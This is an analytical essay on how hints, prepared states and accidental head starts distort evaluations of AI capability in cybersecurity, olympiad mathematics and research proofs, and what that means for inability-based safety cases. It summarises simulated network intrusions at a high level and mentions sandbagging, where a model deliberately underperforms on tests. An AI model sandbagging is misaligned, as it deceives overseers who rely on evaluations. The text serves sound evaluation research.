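One published prompt directs the agent to a function and its line numbers in the FreeBSD file. Vidoc Security explains that the model chose those lines itself when it split the file into 42 pieces, so they were not a hint from the testers. That makes this test much fairer than AISLE's first one. It shows that a strong public model can find the function when told only which file to examine. The testers still supplied the file, and they do not report how many false alarms the other 41 pieces produced.

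The result also conflicts with Semgrep's, where Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file runs and explained it fully in only one of eight runs on the function. If its true rate were one in eight, three successes in a row would happen about once in 500 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain them. Splitting the file and letting the agent consult other code may explain the difference. Vidoc Security may also have graded more generously. It published prompts for FreeBSD and Botan but not for OpenBSD.

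Scanning one file cost less than $30. At that price, scanning all 35,000 FreeBSD files would cost up to about $1 million, but scanning the 500 most promising would cost at most $15,000, which is in the range of what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. So a patient company with a public model might well have found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look, provided it ranked the right file near the top and could deal with the false alarms.

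Other claims went further. Theori's *You Don't Need Mythos*, a white paper for the company's own scanner, claims that its standard scan found every flaw Anthropic had showcased, along with twelve new ones in the same programs. *Finding zero days with any model* (August 2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes a researcher who reproduced such findings by building a workflow around commercial models. The locations of the famous flaws were public by then, so the people designing these scans could tell when they were working. The twelve new flaws are better evidence, because nobody could have adjusted the scan to find them.

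### Flaws nobody had pointed out

New flaws also make the fairest comparison between the companies. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counts three FreeBSD security advisories that credit AISLE in April 2026 and three that credit Anthropic, one of them from late March. AISLE found its three with its full product and a human researcher, so they show what its system can do but not how much a small model contributes. The counts also don't show how much code each company searched. Other counts favour Mythos. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Firefox fixed 423 security flaws that April, 271 of them found with Mythos. It also reports that Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used download tool that other AI scanners had already examined.

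Anthropic also compared its own models under equal conditions, which removes the dispute about hints. Each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest of five severity levels, and Mythos caused 595. Mythos reached the highest level, complete control of the program, ten times, and the older models never did. A crash requires finding a flaw, so Mythos was only about twice as good at finding flaws as models that anyone could already use. An Opus user with a checker could probably have closed part of that gap with more runs. One run per entry point is too few to show how far behind the older models were at the highest level.

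## Case study: hints in olympiad and research mathematics

AISLE and its critics disagreed about how much its choice of code had helped the models, and other companies had to run the fairer tests. A similar argument began in mathematics in July 2025, over two short sentences in a prompt. This time, the researchers who had added the sentences removed them and ran their system again.

### Two added sentences

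The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year for top school students. Huang and Yang built a system around Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available Google model, that solved five of the six problems from 2025. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. A second prompt then tells the model to look for errors, and it revises the solution until it passes five checks. The model could not search the web or run code.

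For Problem 1, Huang and Yang added the sentence "Let us try to solve the problem by induction" directly after the problem. For Problem 2, they suggested analytic geometry, which means solving a geometry problem with coordinates. They admit that both sentences are hints but argue that they mainly saved computation, because a system that tried several methods would have tried induction and analytic geometry anyway. They also say that the model's first try at Problem 2 was right except for small calculation errors, which the checking stage caught. But the model apparently had the hint on that try, so it is weak evidence of what the model would have done alone.

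Problem 1 shows how much work a general hint can leave. In it, n straight lines have to cover a triangle of grid points with n points along each side. The question is how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever n is.

A solver can use induction by proving that, when n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along an edge of the triangle. Removing that line and the points on it leaves the same problem one size smaller, with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, which can be worked out by hand. The hint doesn't mention edges, so the model still had to find this fact and prove it, which was probably harder than deciding to use induction.

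### Taking the sentences out

In version 3 of the paper, Huang and Yang removed only the two sentences, and the system solved both problems again. In version 4, from October 2025, they repeated this with two more models, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and each solved the same five problems without hints. These results support their original argument.

Even without the hint, the model chose the method that the hint suggested at least once on each problem. On Problem 1, it proved the fact about edges and then used induction. On Problem 2, which is about two circles that cross, it put the centres of the circles on one axis and the line through their crossing points on the other, as in the hinted proof.

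How often it would do so is less clear. Huang and Yang say that the hint-free runs had a "higher computational cost" but don't report how much higher, or how many runs failed, which would have settled the question. If the hint-free runs took three times as much computation, the hints were worth less than two bits, and if they took a thousand times as much, about ten. A factor in the millions is very unlikely. One call to the model uses up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning, so at ten calls per run, a million runs could take over 300 billion tokens, far more than two researchers would use on a school contest. A hundred runs would take at most about 33 million tokens, which would be easily within their means.

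The factor was probably small. Problem 1 asks about every whole number n from 3 upwards, and induction is the standard first method for such statements. A geometry problem about circles and lines has perhaps ten standard methods, and coordinates are a well-known one. As in the second section, a system without a hint can guess it, so the hint saves at most the work of trying the candidates. Because the two hints belong to separate problems, a system with ten candidate methods for each would need 20 runs to try them all. If one proof had needed both hints at once, the system would have needed 100.

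Coordinates also suit a language model better than they suit most contestants. The calculation in Problem 2 fills pages, so a student with four and a half hours for three problems might sensibly avoid it. The calculation is routine for the model, and Huang and Yang call Problem 2 the easiest of the six for AI.

### The problem that all three models failed

None of the three models solved Problem 6. Two stronger systems, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think, had also missed it that July, though they solved the other five problems. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a board of 2,025 by 2,025 squares, leaving exactly one square bare in every row and every column.

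The minimum is 2,112 tiles, from an arrangement that uses the fact that 2,025 is 45 times 45. Leaving the squares on a diagonal bare takes 4,048 tiles, which is easy to mistake for the minimum. The hint "notice that 2,025 is a square" is shorter than Huang and Yang's, but it reveals a good part of the idea. Naming a standard method would probably have helped much less.

Problem 6 therefore limits what we can conclude from the hint-free result. More runs, a checking stage and a change of model replaced the hints on Problems 1 and 2 but did not produce the missing idea for Problem 6. Huang and Yang's system might have solved it with a few hundred more runs, or it might have needed a million.

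The other five problems are little help in deciding, because they were unusually easy. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rated five of the 2025 problems 25 or lower and Problem 6 at 50, a level he calls "brutal" and had given to only two other problems (Epoch AI, 2025). A normal year has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 there were almost no problems between those that a general hint could speed up and the one that defeated every model, and graded hints would have been most informative in that range.

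### Research problems with documented help

It is harder to judge what a helper gave away on an open research problem than on a contest problem, whose solution and difficulty are known. In the four cases below, the people involved described the help in some detail.

| Problem | Help from people | Who found the decisive step | Attempts without the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of a black-hole equation | An easier case to solve first, chosen by a physicist who knew the answer | GPT-5 Pro, after the easier case | One, which failed |
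| Step sizes for gradient descent | An earlier paper with a weaker result | GPT-5 Pro got about halfway | Stronger models found the full result |
| Knuth's three cycles | Reminders to keep notes | Claude, within about an hour | None reported |
| Riemann hypothesis | A general direction, from a specialist | Alpöge and Claude together | None reported |

As described in the first section, GPT-5 Pro found the black-hole symmetries after a warm-up in flat space. There is further reason to doubt that it lacked an insight on its first try. Lupsasca explains that a classical procedure finds such symmetries: write down a general form for the symmetry, require that it leave the equation unchanged, and solve the resulting conditions. The procedure is laborious for a black hole but needs no new idea. The model's wrong first answer, that no interesting symmetries existed, therefore looks more like a failure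 to carry out the work than a missing insight.

The warm-up also contained most of the solution in different coordinates, although the model worked out that part itself. A change of coordinates turns the black-hole equation into the flat one exactly, so once the model had the flat symmetries, it only had to translate them. Lupsasca suggests this is one way the model may have found the answer. To learn whether the physicist's choice of warm-up mattered, a tester could tell fresh copies of the model to "solve a simpler version first" and let them choose the version.

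### A helped result and a stronger model

The second case, also from Bubeck and colleagues, is about gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. Three mathematicians had asked how large the steps can be while guaranteeing that no step lowers the function more than the one before. In the first version of their paper, they proved that the guarantee holds for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change, and fails for steps above 1.75/L. In the second version, they proved that it holds all the way up to 1.75/L.

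Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the condition. After about 17 minutes, it had a correct proof for steps up to 1.5/L. He thinks some experts could have done this in hours, but most would have needed days. This was his first experiment of this kind, so he did not select it from many failed attempts.

The model had substantial help. The paper gave it a proof to build on and a range for the answer, between 1/L and 1.75/L, and the request implied that an improvement was possible. GPT-5 Pro's proof is a tidier variant of the one it had been given. The mathematicians' own proof of the full result depends on a clever weighting of several inequalities, which the model did not find.

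OpenAI's internal models later derived the full 1.75/L from the question alone after reasoning for a few hours. Because these were different models, GPT-5 Pro's own chance of solving the whole task unaided remains unknown. Their success does show that a slightly later model may manage without help a step that an earlier one missed with a good deal of help, and a developer who relies on an inability argument has to plan for that.

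### Knuth's three cycles

Knuth (2026), in *Claude's Cycles*, describes a problem that came up while he was writing a volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. There is one point for every ordered triple of numbers from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way roads leave each point, and each road raises a different one of the three numbers by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. The task is to divide all the roads into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once, by a rule that works for every m above 2.

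Knuth had solved the case m = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16, but had not found a general rule. Stappers then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's exact wording. The only guidance Stappers gave was to write up each experiment in a file before starting the next.

Claude tried simple formulas, then brute force, then patterns borrowed from two dimensions. In experiment 15, it sorted the points into layers by the sum of their three numbers, so that every road leads from one layer to the next. The layers helped a search program find solutions for single values of m, but not a general rule, and in experiment 25 Claude noted that searching alone would not give one. In experiment 30, it went back to a solution that a random search had found in experiment 20 and noticed that the choice of road in each layer depended on just one of the three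 numbers. In experiment 31, about an hour after it started, it turned this into a rule that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers checked the rule for all odd m up to 101, and Knuth proved it.

The crux step, if there was one, was the layers together with the later observation about them. Claude, not Stappers, came up with both. The wording of the problem did imply that a solution exists, so Claude had less reason to doubt that there was one.

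The order to keep notes is harder to classify. It contains no information about the mathematics, but Claude found the rule by returning to a result from ten experiments earlier, which it might have lost without the notes. Knuth reports that Stappers had to repeat the order many times, and that some results did disappear when he restarted Claude after errors. Help of this kind can raise the crux-finding rate a lot without giving away any of the crux. Since a program could provide it, a tester should count it as part of the solver and include it in the unaided runs.

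Knuth reports no second run on odd m from a fresh start. If this was the only attempt, its success is some evidence that Claude was not just lucky, because a solver with a success rate below 5% would very likely have failed. But people write about the attempts that work, and nobody knows how many others gave Claude an open problem that month and got nothing. Knuth's later analysis also found 760 rules of the same general type that work for all odd m, so Claude did not have to find one particular rule.

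Stappers asked Claude to continue with the even values of m under the same guidance, but it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its test programs properly. In another session of about four hours, he suggested a Google tool for solving combinatorial puzzles. Claude could already find solutions for single values of m, and the tool let it do so within seconds, but it still had no general rule.

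Other people solved the even case within days using other models. Ho Boon Suan used GPT-5.3-codex to produce a rule for even m from 8 upwards, then GPT-5.4 Pro to write a 14-page proof. The prompt for the proof named the program to be proved correct and linked to Knuth's note, so GPT-5.4 Pro had a lot to start from. Knuth's account of the odd case had been public since 28 February, and Ho wrote to him on 4 March, so GPT-5.3-codex may have had the idea of layers from the start.

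### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He found it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026) ran four separate checks on it, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and all finished without errors.

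Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on this problem and had learned the tools he thought it might need. He says he had Claude work with him on combining two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. He then steered the work to the counterpart of that setting in the real problem. From there, by his account, Claude got ahead of him and made dozens of suggestions that astonished him.

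He gives one example. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for other number systems, and one of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on counting how many times certain functions hit zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of such repeated zeros. The simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to look at long chains of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift taking the place of one repetition. Claude proposed a chain length of about the square root of the range of primes under study. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists chains of that length among the tools behind the proof's one hard estimate.

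Alpöge's contribution was substantial and more than a single hint. He chose the starting point, which took years of preparation. His account doesn't make clear whether he or Claude first thought of the chains. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section on how much Alpöge mattered. Running the same model many times on the problem statement alone would help answer that, but no one has reported such a run.

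The closest comparison is an earlier result about the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the human input there consisted mostly of messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which seem to have helped Claude overcome its doubt that it could make progress. If those messages were sent regardless of what Claude was doing, the result counts as unaided. But it was a much smaller result, and Scientific American wrote at the time that the Riemann hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved". The two cases are compatible with a large contribution from Alpöge, but they differ in too many ways to measure it.

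Experts tend to overrate solvers in hindsight, but their opinions from before the proof are no more reliable, and here one expert underrated the solver. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October 2026, five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem was still out of AI's reach and guessed that people and AIs together might make further progress around 2050.

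### Saving search or supplying the idea

One test of a hint is whether the helper could have sent it without reading the problem. "Keep going", "write up your experiments" and "solve a simpler version first" are all generic in this sense, and "try induction" is almost as generic. A program can add the first three to every problem, so if they help, the solver could have had that help all along.

Whether a system could find a problem-specific hint by trying every candidate depends on how many candidates there are and how quickly it can rule out a wrong one. A contest problem might have ten candidate methods, and a failed attempt takes minutes. Alpöge's direction combined two ideas. A list of 1,000 known techniques contains nearly 500,000 pairs, and a wrong pair may look promising for weeks. A system could not have found his combination by trying every pair, although Claude might have reached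 it by reasoning.

Expert guidance can also fail to help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes attempts to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in geometry. GPT-6 Astra found none, even with an expert guiding it. Pharos, which Liu presents as his group's own system, runs many copies of the same model as a research team and found a new proof in 20 hours without guidance. The comparison is uneven because Pharos probably used far more computation. Still, a tester who saw only the guided failure would have concluded that the model was a long way from a proof, when it mostly needed more time and better organisation.

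The best test is still to remove the hint and try again, as Huang and Yang did, but in research this works only for a short time. Liu recounts that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be one unit apart. Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Any run begun after the first announcement could have started from the news that the conjecture was false, which is the same hint as telling a student that Euler was wrong.

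Ideas can also reach a model before anybody announces them. When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. If that happened, the runs looked unaided but included a revealing hint.

Mathematicians can avoid both problems by testing models on results they have proved but not yet shown to anyone. In February 2026, eleven of them released ten lemmas from their current research. Liu reports that reviewers accepted about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model and six from a Google DeepMind system. If the eleven had also written graded hints for each lemma beforehand, they could have measured how much help the systems still needed on each lemma that both missed.

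## Evaluation reports: models that fail alone and pass with help

AI companies already use graded hints when testing models on some dangerous tasks. Before releasing a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a report that includes its safety test results. A few of these cards compare what the model did alone with what it did after testers gave it a plan or part of the solution. The companies use this comparison in inability arguments, where misjudging the gap between the two results can make a capable model look safe.

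### From a failed test to a safety claim

An inability argument is one kind of *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, showed how a developer could write one about cyberattacks. They start from the claim that a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk and replace it with narrower claims until a test can settle them:

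1. The developer picks a scenario of harm. In their example, someone with little expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
2. The developer picks test tasks that stand in for the scenario. Goemans and colleagues suggest *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
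3. The developer sets a threshold score, ideally by measuring how novices and apprentices do on the same tasks.
4. Testers run the model and show that they made a serious effort to bring out its abilities, with better prompts, tools and extra training.

The developer needs to test only the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The argument can still fail at each step. For example, Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks that the model does badly on. They say an evaluator may give an agent hints, but they don't say how to score a task that the model passes only with a hint.

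Even a well-run test covers only the tools, prompts and computing time that the testers tried. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that cyber tests can understate the danger if testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, or if the model gets stuck on something a person could easily handle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

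Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend conservative thresholds, so that a modest improvement after release does not make the model dangerous. But a developer can't tell from a score of zero how close a model is to succeeding, because a model that misses one step scores the same as one that hardly gets started. Testers add hints to tell them apart, although, as explained in the second section, only a failure with the hint puts a limit on the unaided success rate.

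### Hints that the model found by itself

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) covers a model that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI had not yet built a simulated network for the model to attack, so it tested the model on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges. These challenges already include some help because, as OpenAI notes, the solver knows there is a flaw and gets a hint on how to approach it.

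The model also found help online, because people publish their solutions to old challenges. When it could browse, it succeeded in 29.6% of attempts at professional-level challenges. After OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions, the rate was 17.7%. On college-level challenges, the rate fell from 56.8% to 39%. These lower rates were about the same as the rates without browsing, and OpenAI concluded that web access had probably not made the model a better hacker.

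That conclusion is sensible for new targets, which have no published solutions. But an attacker exploiting a well-known flaw can let the model read the same pages, so the higher rate is probably the better estimate for that attacker.

### OpenAI's simulated networks

Two months later, OpenAI (2025) reported the retailer test from the first section, in which o3 and o4-mini failed when given only the goal and when given a rough plan, but usually succeeded when given partial solution code. OpenAI also recorded how far each run got.

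The attack has five stages. The attacker starts from one machine inside the network and finds two servers, one that runs the online shop and one that builds its software. The second server has no password protection and holds the shop administrator's login details. The attacker logs in with them, uses a publicly documented flaw in the shop software to run commands on its server, and from there reaches the company's cloud storage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) repeats the test with a third model, ChatGPT agent, and describes where all three stopped.

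| Help | How far o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent got |
|---|---|
| Goal only | Found both servers, and occasionally the login details |
| Rough plan naming the relevant machines and their order | Reliably found the login page and login details, but no way to run commands on the shop's server |
| Partial solution code | Usually reached the sensitive data |

This network had at least two hard steps for these models. The plan got them past the first, working out which machines mattered, and the code got them past the second. Reporting only that they "passed with help" would leave out that there were two hard steps and that each took a different kind of help.

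A person might also have supplied the second hard step. The flaw in the shop software was public, so someone with moderate experience could have looked it up and told the model how to use it. The test supports OpenAI's conclusion that neither o3 nor o4-mini posed a high risk of "autonomous operations", but it provides less evidence about an attacker who works alongside the model.

The security firm Irregular, which OpenAI's card calls Pattern Labs, tested that question with its own challenges. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. Irregular also saw the models sometimes fail because they found the crux step and then ignored it.

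OpenAI's second scenario was closer to a task with one crux step. It had only two machines, and o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help but never completed the final exploit. It also failed when given the plan. With partial solution code, even the older models o1 and o3-mini succeeded, though they had failed the retailer scenario with the same kind of help.

### How much thirty failures prove

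OpenAI ran the retailer scenario 30 times in each setup and the smaller one 16 times. For the runs without code, it reported the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, which is a reasonable way to represent a patient attacker. All of those runs failed, so its estimate was zero.

Thirty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt, by the formula for runs without an event. At that rate, an attacker with 12 attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. For the smaller scenario, the limits are 17% per attempt and 89% for 12 attempts. OpenAI would have needed about 700 straight failures to show that an attacker with 12 attempts would succeed less than 5% of the time.

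OpenAI tested several versions of each model, which adds some evidence if they all behave alike. The runs that failed even with a plan also help, because a user who works out the plan gives the model only what it already had in those runs. Still, the tests are better evidence of where these models got stuck than of how rarely they would succeed.

### One year later

In April 2026, a model took over a larger simulated network without help. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack from the first section, which would take a person about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In December the institute reported on a harder range, "Zero Energy". The table gives the number of complete takeovers.

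| Reported | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
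| Summer 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the institute had found by July that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over The Last Ones, its simulated company network. About five months earlier, in February, no run had got past step 22.

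Models beat the Zero Energy range even sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose system card dates from July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer".

OpenAI's retailer and the institute's ranges are different networks, so this comparison can't give an exact date. But o3 failed a five-stage attack even with a plan, and twelve months later a model from another company finished a 32-step attack without one. By the standards of the second section, o3 was far from success, but that applied only to o3 and was little indication of how soon a better model would arrive.

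Developers therefore have to renew an inability argument with each model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes how engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to write down in advance how they will revise theirs. Cheaper models that anyone can download matter too, because their developers cannot withdraw them. NIST, the American standards agency, found that one of these, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

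Ten attempts are also too few to rank the models reliably. Kimi K3 finished once, while Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in the institute's April test and never finished. But a model that finishes one run in ten on average would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so the two may be equally capable. Results depend on the amount of computing too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens on this range, and the institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

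### Help that nobody meant to give

AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models succeeded without human help on a network with no deliberately planted way in. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The testers had also switched off the model's safeguards, and no security team was watching the network.

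A head start counts as a hint no matter who supplies it. Twelve successes out of twelve make it likely that the model could do everything after the head start, but they don't show how often it would have reached that point by itself. The institute could find out by correcting the error and repeating the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't answer this, because a weaker model can fail even with a head start that a stronger one doesn't need.

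Hints are also harder to write without a planted route. OpenAI knew the five stages of its retailer attack because it had built them, and could turn them into a plan. Nobody knew the stages for Zero Energy before a model broke in, so any graded hints would have to come from successful runs.

### What failures from prepared states can certify

Testers can also start an agent partway through a task, in a *prepared state*. This is a strong hint because it gives the agent everything up to that point. Failures from prepared states can therefore support an inability argument, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out to what extent. They call a record in which every run fails a *clean sheet*.

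In the second section, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyzed two Gemini 1.0 models' failures on a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues, who ran the tests, had assumed beforehand that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at each stage, and reported that the chance of completing the whole task in one try was below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues made no such assumption and asked what the same failures imply about many tries. If each try is a complete run from the start, the failures support a claim that 166 tries have less than a 1% chance of producing a success.

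As the second section noted, the allowance is much smaller if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose a task has k stages, the agent passes each with probability p, and it can make B attempts at single stages. For small p, its chance of finishing is about

- B × p^k if every failure sends it back to the start
- (B × p)^k / k! if it keeps each stage it has passed

With four stages, a p of 1 in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the first formula gives 1 in 10 billion and the second gives about 4 in a million.

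The number of tests needed differs just as much. To certify that a million attempts have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-stage task, testers need about 1,200 failures if the agent starts over after each failure and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Computer intrusions are often closer to the second case, since a stolen password still works after the next step fails. They become more like the first if a security team notices the intruder and changes the passwords.

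A task with one crux step is harder to certify than "Implement paper". Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' limit multiplies small numbers from several stages, which works only if the agent fails at all of them. Suppose the agent passes four of five stages easily and always fails at the fifth. If it has 100 attempts, it needs at least four for the easy stages and has up to 96 left for the crux. Its chance of finishing stays below 1% only if its success rate at the crux is below about 1 in 9,600. Showing this at 95% confidence takes around 29,000 straight failures at the crux.

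The calculation assumes that at every stage the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared state. The researchers call this the *transport assumption*, and testing the prepared states can't confirm it. An agent that reaches a stage by itself may have notes or open connections that the testers did not reproduce. It may also improve with practice or find a route that skips a stage. Højmark and colleagues' underestimates, described in the first section, are a sign that the assumption can fail on real tasks.

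To certify anything from a record of failures, testers must fix the number of runs at each stage in advance, and every run must fail.

### Six checks on a hinted pass

The most direct check is to remove the hint and run the model again, as Huang and Yang did with their olympiad problems. If the model fails every time, testers need other evidence of how much the hint revealed. Researchers have tried some of the checks below, at least in part, and the rest are proposals.

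**Evaluation reports should print the hint word for word**, because readers cannot judge a hint from a description. OpenAI's cards call one hint a "rough plan" and another "partial solver code" but reproduce neither, so a reader can't tell how much of the method for breaking into the shop's server the code contained. Huang and Yang printed their two sentences, and AISLE published enough of its prompts for critics to notice how much it had told the models. If the text would help real attackers, the developer can show it to independent reviewers. Goemans and colleagues already want such reviewers to see the transcripts of individual runs. The record should include accidental help, such as a set-up error or a solution that the model found online.

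**Finding the weakest hint that is enough.** Success with a strong hint shows only that the model needs no more help than that. Researchers have tried this check more than any other, in OpenAI's three set-ups and in the software benchmarks with several levels of information. But the levels can be too far apart. OpenAI went straight from a plan to code, when the public description of the flaw in the shop software would have been a useful level in between. If o3 had succeeded with that, anyone with a search engine could have given it the help it needed.

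To find out whether a model would come up with a hint by itself, testers can open 100 new sessions without the hint and ask in each for the 20 most promising next steps. If the hint appears on 30 of the lists, a user who can check the model's suggestions would soon reach it by trying them. If it appears on none, the model proposes it in fewer than about 3% of sessions. The expert best-of-N method also relies on the model's own suggestions, and Fang and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 named the right flaw without a description. Using such lists to judge a hinted pass is still a proposal. A model that is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than it can, could leave the crucial idea off its lists, so finding the hint there is better evidence than not finding it.

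Testers can run many short attempts at the crux alone, since long runs are too expensive to repeat thousands of times. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, enough time for about 60 five-minute attempts at one step. Phuong and colleagues made ten attempts at each stage, and Bogdan and colleagues restarted a model 100 times from each sentence of a solution. Making thousands of attempts at the suspected crux of a dangerous task is a proposal, and it requires a program that can recognise success at that step. The starting point can also give the crux away, because an agent started in front of one faulty component has been shown where to look. Testers can reduce this problem by starting the agent in front of several components, most of them sound.

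A decoy hint helps testers measure how much a real hint's content matters. Any hint reveals that a solution exists and usually gives the model another try. A decoy has the same length and tone as the real hint but points to a plausible wrong place. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time alone, 30% with a decoy and 80% with the real hint. The rise from 10% to 30% doesn't come from the real hint's content, so a tester who compared only 10% with 80% would overestimate how much that content helped.

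OpenAI's three set-ups include no decoy, and adding one to tests of dangerous abilities is only a proposal. Researchers have used similar controls elsewhere. Maier's twirling weight was in effect a decoy, since people said it had helped them when it had not. AISLE's repaired code served as a control for its first experiment, showing that several models would report a flaw in whatever function they saw.

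**Someone who has not seen the failed run should write the hint.** This avoids hints like the olympiad tutor's, which included a diagnosis of GPT-4's mistake. Benchmarks with fixed levels of information pass this check because their designers wrote the hints before any model ran. OpenAI gave every model the same plan, so the plan cannot have been tailored to one model's mistake. Most stories about research fail the check. Lupsasca, for instance, chose the flat-space warm-up after GPT-5 Pro gave its wrong answer.

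A proposed experiment would compare a hint from an expert who has read only the problem and its solution with one from an expert who has also read the failed run. If the second hint works much better, the model lacked a diagnosis of its mistake as well as the idea, and a user who doesn't know the solution would struggle to provide that diagnosis.
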